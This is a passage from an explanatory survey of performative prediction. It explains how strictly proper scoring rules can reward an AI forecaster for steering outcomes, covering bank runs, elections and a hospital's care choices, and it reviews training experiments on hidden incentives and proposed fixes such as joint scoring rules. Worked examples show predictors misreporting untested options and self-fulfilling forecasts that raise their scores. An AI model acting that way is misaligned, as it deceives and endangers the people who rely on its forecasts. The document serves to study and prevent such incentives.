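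Switching to another strictly proper rule doesn't remove this problem. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecaster's average score, plotted against the true probability, is a U-shaped curve that falls from 1 at one end to 0.5 in the middle and rises back to 1. Oesterheld and colleagues use a theorem by the statisticians Gneiting and Raftery, which shows that every strictly proper rule has a curve that bends upwards, though it may be lopsided. The average score for reporting p when the true probability is q is the height at q of the tangent to the curve at p. This tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at p, so a forecaster who can't affect q always lowers their average score by misreporting.

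An honest forecaster's expected score, plotted against the true probability, is a curve that bends upwards, so it is higher at some probabilities than at others. This does no harm until the forecaster can influence the true probability.

### The newspaper's best score

Suppose a newspaper grades the AI system in the bank-run example by the quadratic rule. The forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct once published, but they don't earn the same score, and none of them earns the most:

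| Published forecast | Risk of a run after publication | Inaccuracy, (p − q)² | Unpredictability, q(1 − q) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.844 |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0 | 0.090 | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.892 |

A forecaster gets the best available score by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast is 5.4 percentage points too high, but the inaccuracy lowers the score far less than making the run more predictable raises it. Researchers call this forecast performatively optimal because it has the best expected score once its own influence on the outcome is counted.

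The 90% forecast is instead performatively stable, meaning that once the risk has settled at 90%, no other forecast would score better against that risk. A forecaster who takes the risk as given therefore has no reason to change the forecast. Only a forecaster who accounts for how depositors will react would expect to score better by announcing 100%.

The logarithmic rule still rewards a false forecast that makes a run likely, but the forecast is less extreme. A forecast of 100% would risk a score of minus infinity, because there would be no run 5.4% of the time. The forecast with the best expected score is about 97%, which produces a risk of about 94%.

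The system scores better by causing panic than by keeping depositors calm only because of the numbers in this response function. Its best reassuring forecast, about 3%, leaves the risk 8.2 points above zero, while its most alarming one brings the risk within 5.4 points of 100%. The score does not measure how much depositors would lose in a run.

In the original example, 60% is the tipping point between calm and panic. If it were 40%, so that depositors panicked more easily, the result would reverse. The best-scoring forecast would then be 0%, which leaves a risk of only 5.4%. The best-scoring forecast therefore reassures nervous depositors but causes a run at the bank whose depositors are steadier.

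*Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, the blog post that Oesterheld and colleagues developed into their paper, explains the incentive with a betting example. Suppose a trader owns 100 contracts that each pay $1 if a bank fails, and the bank has a 60% chance of failing. Buying one more contract for 61 cents would alarm other people enough to raise that chance to 60.5%. The trader expects to lose half a cent on the new contract but gain half a cent on each of the original 100. The trader can therefore profit by continuing to buy at prices above the true probability, because each purchase makes the earlier contracts more valuable.

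### When only one forecast is correct

A forecaster can still have an incentive to influence the outcome when only one forecast is correct. In the drift model, where a forecast pulls the risk towards itself, the baseline is the only correct forecast if α is less than 1. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* shows that no strictly proper rule gives the baseline the best score unless the baseline is 0%, 50% or 100%, or the forecast has no influence.

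Suppose the baseline risk is 20% and α = 0.25, so the risk moves a quarter of the way towards the forecast. Under the quadratic rule, an honest forecast of 20% scores 0.68 on average. Publishing 5% lowers the risk to about 16% and scores 0.70 on average. The 5% forecast is 11 percentage points too low, but it scores better because it makes the event less likely and therefore easier to predict.

If α is below one half, the best forecast under the quadratic rule is

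b + α(2b − 1)/(2 − 4α),

or the nearest possible probability if this falls below 0% or above 100%. It exaggerates in whichever direction the baseline already leans, so a 70% risk becomes a forecast of 80% when α = 0.25. Once α reaches one half, the best forecast is 0% for any baseline below 50% and 100% for any baseline above it.

Self-defeating forecasts create the opposite temptation, to understate the probability, which a check only for exaggeration would miss. In the election example, where confident forecasts keep the favourite's supporters at home, the correct public forecast was about 78%. A pollster graded by the quadratic rule would score better by publishing about 70%, because the lower forecast brings out more supporters and raises the chance of victory to about 83%. The pollster's average score rises from 0.65 to 0.69.

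### How inaccurate the best forecast can be

For a forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the size of the error depends on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome and on the shape of the scoring rule. At the best-scoring forecast, a small change in either direction no longer improves the score. With smooth functions, this gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p).

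Here f′(p) is the slope of the response function, which measures the forecast's influence. The slope of the honest forecaster's score curve is g(p), and the curvature, g′(p), is how quickly that slope changes. A forecaster gains more from moving the probability where the score curve is steeper, and loses more from misreporting where it is more curved.

For the quadratic rule, g(p)/g′(p) equals p − 0.5. In the drift example, the influence was 0.25 and the best forecast was 5%, which is 45 points below one half. Multiplying 0.25 by 45 points gives an error of 11.25 points, which is the difference between the published 5% and the resulting risk of 16.25%.

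The error is zero only if f′(p) is zero, meaning small changes in the forecast have no influence at that point, or g(p) is zero, meaning the score curve is flat there, as the quadratic rule's curve is at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for a smooth response function drawn at random from a suitably spread-out range, there is zero probability that any correct forecast strictly between 0% and 100% is also the best-scoring one.

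An honest forecast still scores best when nobody acts on it. The response function is then completely flat, a case to which the theorem's assumptions give no weight. Many real forecasts are close to that case. The theorem also concerns exact equality, so the best-scoring forecast could be wrong by only a tiny fraction of a percentage point.

The formula also gives limits on the error. Under the quadratic rule, the error can be at most half the greatest slope of the response function. Under the logarithmic rule, it can be at most about 0.22 times that slope:

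| Greatest change in risk per one-point change in forecast | Largest error, quadratic rule | Largest error, logarithmic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 0.10 points | 5 points | 2.2 points |
| 0.25 points | 12.5 points | 5.5 points |

A forecast with little influence can therefore be only slightly wrong, but a nearly correct forecast may still have changed the outcome enormously. Suppose 60% is the only correct forecast, and each point the forecast moves from 60% moves the risk 0.9 points in the same direction. A forecast of 100% then produces a risk of 96%. It is only 4 points off, although it has made the risk 36 points higher than the correct forecast would have. It scores 0.92, while the correct forecast scores 0.52. Oesterheld and colleagues use cases like this to prove that under any strictly proper scoring rule, an inaccurate forecast can outscore the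 only correct one.

They also ran simulations with five possible outcomes instead of two. They generated 1,000 random linear response functions and found the best-scoring forecast under the quadratic rule for 948 of them, stopping the others because they took too long. The error, measured as the straight-line distance between the forecast and the true probabilities, averaged 0.10. Half the errors were above 0.076 and a quarter were above 0.138. If a forecast overstates one outcome's probability and understates another's by the same amount, distances of 0.076 and 0.138 correspond to errors of about 5 and 10 percentage points in each probability.

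Errors of that size were common partly because the random functions gave forecasts so much influence. The study's figures suggest that a change in the forecast could, on average, move the true probabilities by up to about 0.56 times as much. Few published forecasts are likely to have that much influence. Influence also explained only part of the variation in error. Its correlation with error was 0.31, compared with 0.41 for the distance between the correct forecast and one that gave all five outcomes equal probability.

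All these results assume a forecaster who knows the response function and chooses the forecast with the best expected score. They don't establish whether training produces such a forecaster.

### Steering with honest forecasts

Forbidding false forecasts would help the newspaper's readers only slightly if the AI system replaced its forecast of 100% with the correct forecast of 90%. The risk of a run would fall by 4.6 percentage points. A forecast of 10% would be equally correct and would lower the risk by another 80 points.

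The two kinds of steering also leave different evidence. If the newspaper forecast a certain run at each of 100 such banks, about five would probably avoid one, which would show that the forecasts were wrong. If it forecast a 90% chance of a run at each bank and about 90 had one, comparing the forecasts with the outcomes would show no error, however many of those runs the forecasts had caused.

Scoring rules generally give some correct forecasts better scores than others. *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* proves that for any correct forecast strictly between 0% and 100%, either every higher correct forecast would score better or every lower one would. A correct forecast with others on both sides, like the newspaper's 60%, therefore never scores best. If the rule treats the two outcomes alike, as the quadratic and logarithmic rules do, the correct forecast furthest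 from 50% scores best. The newspaper's 10% and 90% tie, but if the 90% were 95% instead, it would score 0.905 under the quadratic rule, compared with 0.82 for the 10%.

Lopsided scoring rules can favour a particular outcome. Suppose the forecaster's score is minus the squared error, plus a bonus of 1 if a run happens. If the forecast can't affect the outcome, the bonus doesn't change what the forecaster should report, so the rule is still strictly proper. If the forecast can affect the outcome, the bonus rewards the forecaster for causing a run. A correct forecast of 90% scores 0.81 on average, while a correct forecast of 10% scores 0.01. Giving the bonus only when no run happens would reverse those scores.

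*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that anyone who tries to make forecasters prefer good outcomes by specifying those outcomes and rewarding forecasts that produce them has in effect built an agent, a system that acts to bring about a goal. The newspaper would then have a system for managing the bank's depositors instead of the source of information about the bank that it wanted.

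A forecaster can also steer people by misreporting something nobody will ever check. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example of this from Othman and Sandholm. A company's owner could face the same situation when choosing between two rescue plans. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has a 25% chance. The owner asks an AI system for both probabilities and follows the plan with the higher one.

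If the system answers honestly, the owner chooses plan A and the system's average score is 0.50. If it instead reports a 20% chance of saving the company under plan A and 25% under plan B, the owner chooses plan B, which cuts the company's real chance from 50% to 25%. The system's average score rises to 0.625 because plan B's outcome is easier to predict. Its forecast for plan B is exactly right, and nobody can test its false forecast for plan A because the owner never tries that plan.

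The incentive would disappear if the owner could see that plan A really had a 50% chance, but then there would be little reason to ask for a forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that, apart from a useless rule that gives the same score whatever happens, no conventional scoring rule always makes correct forecasting the best strategy across a broad range of such situations. Proposed repairs therefore change the set-up. For example, *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) makes several predictors compete.

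### Predictable outcomes can be good or bad

In these examples, rewarding accuracy led one forecaster to cause a bank run, another to calm nervous depositors and a third to bring voters to the polls. In each case the likely outcome became more certain, which raises an honest forecaster's score under rules that treat both outcomes alike. For a company with a 50% risk of failure, an honest forecast scores 0.50. If the risk moves to either 10% or 90%, it scores 0.82, so the forecaster has no reason to prefer the lower risk.

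This indifference is the main danger. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that highly predictable worlds are generally not good ones, since living people, for example, are harder to predict than dead ones. That is a fair warning about an extremely powerful forecaster, but a scoring rule can only favour outcomes that the forecaster's answers can bring about. A single probability about one bank can start a run and do little else. The concern grows if people act on many forecasts from the same system, because the forecasts' effects can add up.

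People who see a bad outcome coming won't always prevent it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a model whose forecast of a stock market fall leads its users to sell, which causes the fall. The shareholders might all be better off if everyone held on, but each does better by selling before the others. In the bank run, too, a depositor who dislikes the forecast has a good reason to join the queue.

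If people can refuse to act on an alarming forecast, the forecaster gains by finding a predictable future that looks good to its readers. Readers may be poor judges of a complicated plan's distant consequences, so they would reject an obvious disaster but might approve a plan whose harm is hard to see.

Accuracy can also conflict with cooperation. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) models people who decide whether to contribute to a shared goal after reading a forecast of what everyone will do. If no one can reach the goal alone, a forecast that nobody will contribute is always self-fulfilling. In some of the networks the paper examines, no accurate forecast leads the whole group to succeed. A forecaster in those networks has to give up some accuracy to get the best result for the group, and would be penalised for this if it were rewarded only for accuracy.

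## When training produces a predictor that uses its influence

A scoring rule can reward influence without producing a forecaster that seeks it. The newspaper's AI system would earn its best score by announcing that a bank run is certain, but it will do so only if training pushes it to or if it works out for itself that this would raise its score. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define useful terms for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. An incentive is present if some behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed if the training method would teach that behaviour to a capable enough learner, and hidden if not. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way, but it may lack the data or ability to do so.

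The theorems about scoring rules cover which incentives exist. Two training methods that use the same scoring rule can still reveal different incentives.

### Retraining and searching with the same score

Suppose that publishing a failure risk of p for a certain kind of company makes its actual risk f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p. This is the drift model with a baseline of 20% and α = 0.5, so 20% is the only correct forecast.

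A forecaster that retrains on the latest outcomes might begin by publishing a 60% chance of failure. Then 40% of the companies fail, so its next forecast is 40%. Then 30% of the next companies fail, so the forecast falls to 30%, then 25%, then 22.5%, and eventually settles at 20%.

Another forecaster tries out many forecasts, records the quadratic score that each one earns, and keeps the best:

| Published forecast | Risk after publication | Average score |
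|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.68 |
| 40% | 30% | 0.56 |
| 60% | 40% | 0.44 |
| 100% | 60% | 0.20 |

The average score is 0.80 − 0.6p, so the search ends at a forecast of 0%, even though one company in ten then fails. Retraining finds the forecast that would have scored best on outcomes that have already happened, while the search finds the forecast that scores best on the outcomes it helps produce. If the forecast starts at 10%, which produces a risk of 15%, retraining raises it and the search lowers it.

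Most AI systems learn in small steps instead of refitting from scratch. Each step follows the gradient, which shows how a slight change to the model would change its score. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* shows that the same contrast applies to this kind of training. Ordinary training treats the recorded outcome, a 1 or a 0, as a constant, which programmers call a stop-gradient. The gradient therefore shows how to fit that outcome better, but not how a different forecast would have changed it. Increasing a 10% forecast by one percentage point would raise the score by about 0.002 if the risk stayed at 15%, but it lowers the score by 0.006 once the risk responds to the forecast.

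Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the rewards its actions earn, can produce a predictor that uses its influence. Treutlein and Hudson point out that two standard methods, policy gradients and Q-learning, can estimate the score each forecast would earn, taking into account the forecast's effect on the outcome. In the example, both methods would favour 0%.

### When retraining settles down

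Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), who introduced the term "performative prediction", proved that repeated retraining converges to a single performatively stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the pattern of outcomes can shift for each unit of change in the model. The strong convexity, γ, measures how sharply the average error rises as the model moves away from its best fit. The smoothness constant, β, limits how quickly the slope of the error can change when the model or the data change. So the model's influence on outcomes has to be weak compared with how strongly the data favour one best fit.

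For a single probability and the quadratic rule, γ equals β, so the condition holds only if moving the forecast by one point moves the true probability by less than one point. Each round of retraining multiplies the remaining error by at most εβ/γ. In the example above this factor is one half, so six rounds bring the forecast from 60% to within a point of 20%.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also proved that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the assumptions is missing. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, makes the same point. The convergence theorem does not cover language models, because the error of a large neural network is not strongly convex in its parameters.

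Retraining can also fail when a small change in the forecast causes a sudden jump in outcomes. For example, a central bank might lend only to banks with a published risk of 50% or more, and a loan might cut a bank's risk from 70% to 10%. If the forecaster publishes 10%, the banks get no loans and 70% of them fail. It retrains and publishes 70%, so the banks get loans and only 10% fail, which sends the forecast back to 10%. Every forecast is wrong by 60 percentage points, no matter how often the forecaster retrains. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), such jumps commonly arise when decision-makers act on a threshold.

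Strongly self-defeating forecasts can also keep retraining from settling. Suppose f(p) = 1 − 1.5p over the relevant range, so that 40% is the correct forecast. Full retraining from 50% gives 25%, then 62.5%, then 6.25%, with ever wider swings. A forecaster that moved only a quarter of the way towards each result would go from 50% to about 44%, 41% and 40.5%. Treutlein and Hudson prove more generally that small enough steps converge near any fixed point where the slope of the response function is below 1, however steeply the function falls.

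### Harm without a strategic forecaster

Retraining works like the newspaper's daily updates, so it can lead to a bad fixed point even if no part of the system is trying to influence anyone. Suppose two newspapers each forecast runs at a series of similar banks, with the response function that has correct forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%. Each newspaper retrains its system on the results of the latest batch of banks. One system starts at 50% and the other at 70%:

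| Rounds of retraining | System that starts at 50% | System that starts at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 75.9% |
| 6 | 26.3% | 82.4% |
| 9 | 13.5% | 87.0% |
| 12 | 10.3% | 89.1% |

The systems might have started in different places because one learned from calm years and the other from a crisis. Both end up accurate, but one newspaper's readers cause about 80 more runs per 100 banks than the other's. Retraining therefore avoids most of the damage in one case and almost none in the other, whereas the search for the best score would have picked 100% from either start.

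Oesterheld and colleagues see an advantage in leaving the choice of fixed point to such accidents, because the system then does not optimise that choice for any goal. This removes the danger of a system that looks for the most predictable future. But an accidental choice can still be harmful, so a newspaper that knew about the tipping point at 60% would have good reason to choose its starting figure carefully.

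Krueger and colleagues give a medical example, a model that rated asthma patients as being at lower risk from pneumonia. This was true in the data because doctors had been treating those patients more aggressively. A hospital that relaxed their treatment because of the prediction would have put them in danger. A successful warning system can cause a similar problem. If high-risk patients get follow-up care and stay well, a model retrained on those results may rate similar patients as low-risk, and the hospital may then withdraw the care that kept them well.

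### Accurate forecasts that nobody should want

Like retraining, Perdomo's method of learning from published forecasts can find accurate public forecasts, but it also works where outcomes jump as the forecast changes and retraining would alternate between forecasts forever. For each new case, one version of the algorithm adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those from similar cases, and picks the forecast at which the total is zero. The finished predictor chooses at random among the rules the algorithm used while learning.

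The method's error shrinks at the same rate as the error in estimating the frequency of an event that nobody can influence. Both are proportional to one over the square root of the number of observations, so four times as many observations halve the error.

Perdomo also proves that forecasts which match outcomes on average across a suitable set of tests are performatively stable, then gives an example in which such forecasts do badly. Suppose a predictor forecasts pupils' risk of dropping out, and the true risk is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. A predictor that mixes forecasts of 50% with forecasts just above 50% matches outcomes on average. About half the pupils drop out, and the average squared error is 0.25, which no other forecast exceeds. Forecasting 0% for everyone would reduce the error to 0.01.

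The same can happen without any jump. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, proved that the only stable model can perform worst once its influence on outcomes is counted, even when retraining reliably finds it. In the drift model with a baseline of 50% and α = 0.6, for example, retraining settles at a forecast of 50%, which has the lowest possible quadratic score, 0.50. A forecast of 100% scores 0.60, even though it is 20 points too high.

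Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them. This conclusion is persuasive in the pupils' case, because a 50% dropout rate is a terrible result when 1% was achievable. But a forecast of 100%, which leads 99% of the pupils to drop out, has the same squared error as the forecast of 0%. A school that wants a predictor to steer outcomes therefore has to specify which outcome it wants. Perdomo accepts that the choice of what to reward matters.

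### How a strategic predictor could arise

*Joint Scoring Rules* lists ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence even though nobody trained it to, including selection. Suppose a firm runs ten versions of a forecasting system, each in a different region, and keeps the one with the best record. One version has a fault that makes it report 0% for every company it assesses. If companies respond as in the linear example, the faulty version scores 0.80 and the honest ones 0.68, so the firm adopts the faulty version in every region. Customers who choose forecasters by their track records could have the same effect on a whole market.

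The separate regions matter because if all ten versions had forecast the same companies, a version that made failures rarer would have raised the other versions' scores as well as its own.

Reinforcement learning on real outcomes could more directly teach a predictor to use its influence, and researchers already train forecasters this way. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) applied it to language models that forecast world events, and found that standard methods could produce extreme overconfidence or gibberish. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey by Xu et al., notes that with adapted methods, the study's 14-billion-parameter model matched the reported accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated. In *FutureWorld* (2026), models predict events that have not happened yet and are trained on the results once they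 are known. Three open models improved over successive days of this training.

These systems are trained in a way that can reveal an incentive to influence outcomes, but their forecasts probably don't have that influence. An election or a court ruling is unlikely to depend on what an experimental model predicts. That would change if a company trained a model on the outcomes of forecasts that its clients had acted on.

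Even then, much would depend on how the training compares answers. GRPO, one of the methods that Xu et al. cover, typically has a model write several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the answers are scored against the same outcome, making that outcome more predictable raises every score by the same amount, so no answer gains an advantage from it. An answer could still gain by moving the outcome closer to its own prediction and further from the others.

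A model could also carry out the search before it answers, by considering several forecasts, predicting how people would react to each, and publishing the one with the best expected score. Developers might build in this step to improve accuracy, or a model might learn to plan this way from other tasks. This could happen even if influence never improved a score in the forecasting training data.

A predictor that uses its influence is hardest to rule out when the model was trained only on historical data. A forecast made today cannot change whether a bank failed in 2008, so a model that reports what it expects to happen gives the same answer to every historical question as a model that picks the report with the best expected score. We therefore can't use the training data to tell which model we have. Once people act on the forecasts, the first model publishes 20% in the linear example and the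 second publishes 0%.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built two tests simple enough that a learner would almost certainly act on any incentive its training revealed. In one test, the learner predicts two numbers that vary randomly around zero, so its best prediction, ignoring its own influence, is 0 for both. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying in the next round. Such a prediction increases the learner's error now but makes a later prediction easier.

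In the other test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. When it cooperates, it loses half a point immediately and gains a whole point in the next round. The researchers set the learner to value only the current round, so it should never cooperate.

Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests, almost never exploiting the later benefit. The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and the method regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed, even though the scoring had not changed and each learner's own training still optimized only for the present.

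Telling a system to ignore the future was not enough to make it do so. Some learners failed even when the method compared them after every round, which left no time for an investment to pay off. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner which cooperates now probably also cooperated a round ago, so it tends to be receiving the benefit when the method compares learners. Q-learning also failed, without any population. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time.

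The researchers also simulated a news site that recommends articles, where seeing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic and readers who dislike the recommendations drift away. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the system more accurate sooner, but it also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. The extra change appeared only in systems with accuracy above 60%; below that level, population-based training caused less change than ordinary training.

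As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated learners between copies of the environment, so that any benefit from one learner's influence went to the next learner placed in that copy. This brought behaviour in the two simple tests close to normal in most settings, but it did not work for the news site.

These learners were tiny, and the researchers built the opportunity for influence into every environment. The experiments are good evidence that changing the training method can lead a learner to adopt a strategy that the score already rewarded, but they don't show how often this happens in real systems.

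*Joint Scoring Rules* reports a later simulation in which a decision-maker chooses among eight actions after reading a model's predictions for each. During training, the gradient was deliberately allowed to flow through the predictions' effect on the choice. The model became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker took and less accurate about actions in general, while the decision-maker's results stopped improving. Cutting that part of the gradient reduced the influence the model had already learned to exert, which is consistent with the stop-gradient argument.

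Nobody appears to have published a comparable test on a language model in 2025 or 2026. *Conditioning Predictive Models* proposed one in 2023, in which testers tell a model that people will try to do whatever it predicts, ask it which experiment they will run next and what the result will be, and check whether it favours simple experiments. A sharper version would state the response function. If the model is told that f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p, it should answer 20% if it is honest and 0% if it is trying to get the best quadratic score. An answer of 20% would be only mildly reassuring, because stating the formula also hints at what the tester is looking for.

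### How safe is ordinary supervised training?

Treutlein and Hudson make the best case that a trained predictor is fairly safe. When a model learns from historical data, trying to shape events does not improve its training score, and misreporting lowers it. If the model later learns from outcomes that its forecasts did affect, ordinary gradient steps still treat those outcomes as fixed. Such a model should tend towards correct public forecasts without favouring those that make outcomes most predictable. People can rely on its figures, and they can try to limit its use to questions where only one forecast is correct and that forecast is harmless.

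The reply is that a capable model may reason its way to using its influence even if training doesn't encourage it. It has to consider its influence just to predict accurately. To find the newspaper's three correct forecasts, for example, a model must predict how depositors will react to each possible announcement. It could then find the best-scoring announcement with little extra work. Whether it would publish that announcement depends on what it is trying to achieve, which historical data do not determine. Treutlein and Hudson concede that even with the right incentives on every training example, a model may pursue a different objective on new questions.

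So far this reply rests on argument. No experiment has shown a language model trained only on historical data misreporting a forecast to make the outcome easier to predict. In the news-site simulation, only the more accurate systems caused extra change, which fits the idea that capability matters, but population-based training pushed those systems toward causing it.

In practice, ordinary supervised training may not describe the systems that people will use. Developers commonly apply reinforcement learning to language models after pretraining, and a model that has learned to look for whatever raises its reward may do the same when forecasting. Companies also compare versions of their products and keep the ones that perform best. Even if a forecaster learned only from history at every gradient step, a company could still select it for forecasts that came true because people believed them.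 Consequence-invariant training would have to cover this selection as well as the gradient steps.

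## Scoring rules and competing predictors

A developer who cannot rule out that a predictor will use its influence over outcomes can try to ensure that doing so would not improve its score. Seeking the best expected score would then be harmless, because an honest forecast would achieve it. Researchers have tried to do this by changing the scoring rule, asking for a separate forecast for each possible response, and making two predictors compete.

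### A rule with very uneven stakes

The size of a forecaster's error depends on the ratio of the honest score curve's slope to its curvature. Oesterheld and colleagues use a curve on which that ratio is the same everywhere. For a yes-or-no event, their exponential rule amounts to

score = e^(Kp) × (1/K + y − p),

where p and y are the forecast and the outcome, as in the quadratic rule, and K is a number that the designer picks. Honesty still scores best when forecasts have no influence. When they do, the best forecast between 0% and 100% satisfies

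p − f(p) = f′(p)/K,

so a larger K means a smaller error. In the drift example with a baseline of 20% and α = 0.25, the quadratic rule's best forecast was 5%, which produced a risk of 16%. With K = 25, the best forecast is 21.3%, which produces a risk of 20.3%.

For any limit on the slope of the response function, a designer can make the error as small as they like by choosing a large enough K. (The formula for K in the proof gives half the value that the proof's own bound requires, so anyone using it should double the result.) But a larger K also makes the stakes more uneven, because the cost of a small misreport grows exponentially with the true probability:

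| K | Largest error if influence is at most 0.25 | Cost of a small misreport at 75% risk, compared with 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 points | 12 times |
| 25 | 1 point | 270,000 times |
| 50 | 0.5 points | 72 billion times |

With K = 25, a misreport that costs a human forecaster one cent when the risk is 25% would cost about $2,700 when the risk is 75%. Training an AI system on these scores would do almost nothing to teach it to tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially, so a different formula would not solve the problem.

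The guarantee also requires a known limit on the forecast's influence. No such limit exists where the response to the forecast jumps, as when a central bank lends only if the forecast is above a cut-off.

Uneven stakes cause a further problem if one system forecasts several events and tries to maximise its total score. Suppose it covers two banks, one with a 20% risk of a run and the other with a 60% risk. With K = 25, overstating the safer bank's risk by 10 percentage points would increase the system's total score if doing so raised the other bank's risk by as little as 0.01 percentage points. The rule gives the system an incentive to forecast each bank's risk honestly only if that forecast cannot affect the other bank.

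For a single question with three or more possible answers, no rule can give the same guarantee. Suppose a bank may survive alone, merge or fail. A forecast is then a point in a triangle, and the honest forecaster's score, plotted above the triangle, forms a bowl-shaped surface. To keep errors small, this surface must bend sharply in every direction, relative to its steepness. An exponential surface can do this in the uphill direction, but along a contour line a surface bends only as much as the contour does. Every contour would therefore have to curve as tightly as a tiny circle, which is impossible for contours that stretch across the whole triangle. A forecaster can exploit the weak bending along a contour if shifting the forecast in that direction pushes the true probabilities uphill.

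Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the designer knows only the limit on influence, some error is unavoidable under every proper rule. When influence is weak, this minimum error shrinks no faster than in proportion to the influence. Splitting the question into three yes-or-no questions and asking the same system all three does not help, because the three scores add up to another proper rule for the original question.

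### Audits and flat fees

In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Alan Chan adds an auditor who may catch a misreport and impose a fine. The chance of failing the audit grows with the gap between the forecast and the baseline probability. If that chance equals the square of the gap, and the forecaster's quadratic score runs from −1 to 0, a fine of 2 moves the best forecast in the same drift example from 5% to 17%, and a fine of 7 moves it to 19%.

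No fine, however large, moves it all the way to 20%. The auditor would catch only one in 10,000 one-point misreports, so the expected fine for very small misreports is almost zero, while the gain from influence shrinks more slowly. Chan proves that fines leave some error under every strictly proper rule, in both the drift and the reversion models, except at a few special baselines such as 50%.

Chan's solution is to pay the forecaster a fixed fee instead of paying for accuracy. Only the risk of a fine depends on the forecast. The forecaster then gains nothing by influencing the outcome and does best by publishing the baseline. For a human expert, this resembles a salary with penalties for misconduct.

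Chan notes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. A developer could subtract a penalty from a training score, but would first have to detect the misreport. The audit works only if somebody can find out the true probability, and if that were easy, nobody would need the forecaster. The audit might still be useful as an occasional check on a system that makes thousands of forecasts, even if each check takes a lot of work.

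The audit also checks the forecast against the baseline, not against the risk after publication. In the election example, a flat fee with audits would therefore reward publishing the baseline of 90%, even though publishing it would lower the candidate's chance to 64%.

### A separate forecast for each response

A published forecast affects a bank only through what people do after reading it. If the forecast gives a separate probability for each possible response, publishing it therefore doesn't change those probabilities, at least in principle. In the central bank example, no single public forecast could be correct, but "10% with a loan and 70% without" is correct whether or not the central bank lends.

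This approach works best when one decision-maker chooses from a short list of options. A newspaper could hardly list everything that thousands of depositors might do. A forecast can also influence the outcome if the options are vague. *Joint Scoring Rules* gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast about each restaurant without specifying the meal. A forecast that the diner will dislike a restaurant may lead them to order something cheap there, and so dislike the restaurant.

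Even with precise options, a predictor can steer the choice by misreporting an option that nobody will then test, as it did with the company owner's two rescue plans. *Joint Scoring Rules* describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. If the hospital asks for a single forecast, the predictor gets its best score by answering 70%, the closest it can get to 90% without triggering the care.

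If the hospital instead asks for one forecast with the extra care and another without it, the honest answers are 20% and 90%. The hospital gives the care, and the predictor scores 0.68 on average under the quadratic rule. If the predictor falsely reports 95% with the care and 90% without, the hospital withholds the care, and 70 more patients in every 100 die. The predictor's average score rises to 0.82 because the 90% forecast is exactly right and the false 95% is never tested.

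According to *Joint Scoring Rules*, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a decision-maker with a single predictor always takes the best option.

### What it costs to test the other option

The hospital could make the predictor answerable for both forecasts by sometimes choosing the option that looks worse. A method for this comes from research on decision markets, in which traders bet on what would follow from each option and the bets guide the choice. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a longer account of the research behind *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes the method, which appears in the 2011 paper *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*. The decision-maker gives every option a nonzero probability of being chosen, then divides the predictor's score by the probability of the option that was chosen.

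Suppose the hospital takes the better-looking option 99% of the time and the other option 1% of the time. It multiplies the predictor's score by about 1 when it takes the better-looking option and by 100 when it takes the other. On average, each forecast then contributes its full score whichever option looks better, so the predictor gains nothing by steering the choice and does best by reporting both forecasts honestly.

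However, the hospital would withhold useful care from one patient in 100, causing about seven extra deaths per 1,000 patients. If it cut the chance to one in 10,000, the extra deaths would fall to about seven per 100,000. But it would then test the less attractive option only once per 10,000 patients on average, and that result would count 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Training on such rare, heavily weighted results would take an enormous amount of data.

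The hospital must also know the exact chances and obey the draw. If the predictor expects doctors to refuse when the draw selects a terrible option, it can misreport that option's effects without risking a test. Few people would want the doctors to obey in that case, so this method suits choices where even the worst option is tolerable.

### Two predictors paid for the difference

Rubi Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* proposes having at least two predictors forecast the outcome of every option. With two, each receives its own score minus the other's. A change that makes the outcome easier to predict raises both scores equally, so a predictor can gain only by being more accurate than its rival.

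If the predictors disagree about an option, the decision-maker goes by the more favourable forecast. In the hospital example, suppose both predictors correctly report a 90% risk without extra care. The results then depend on what they report about the risk with it:

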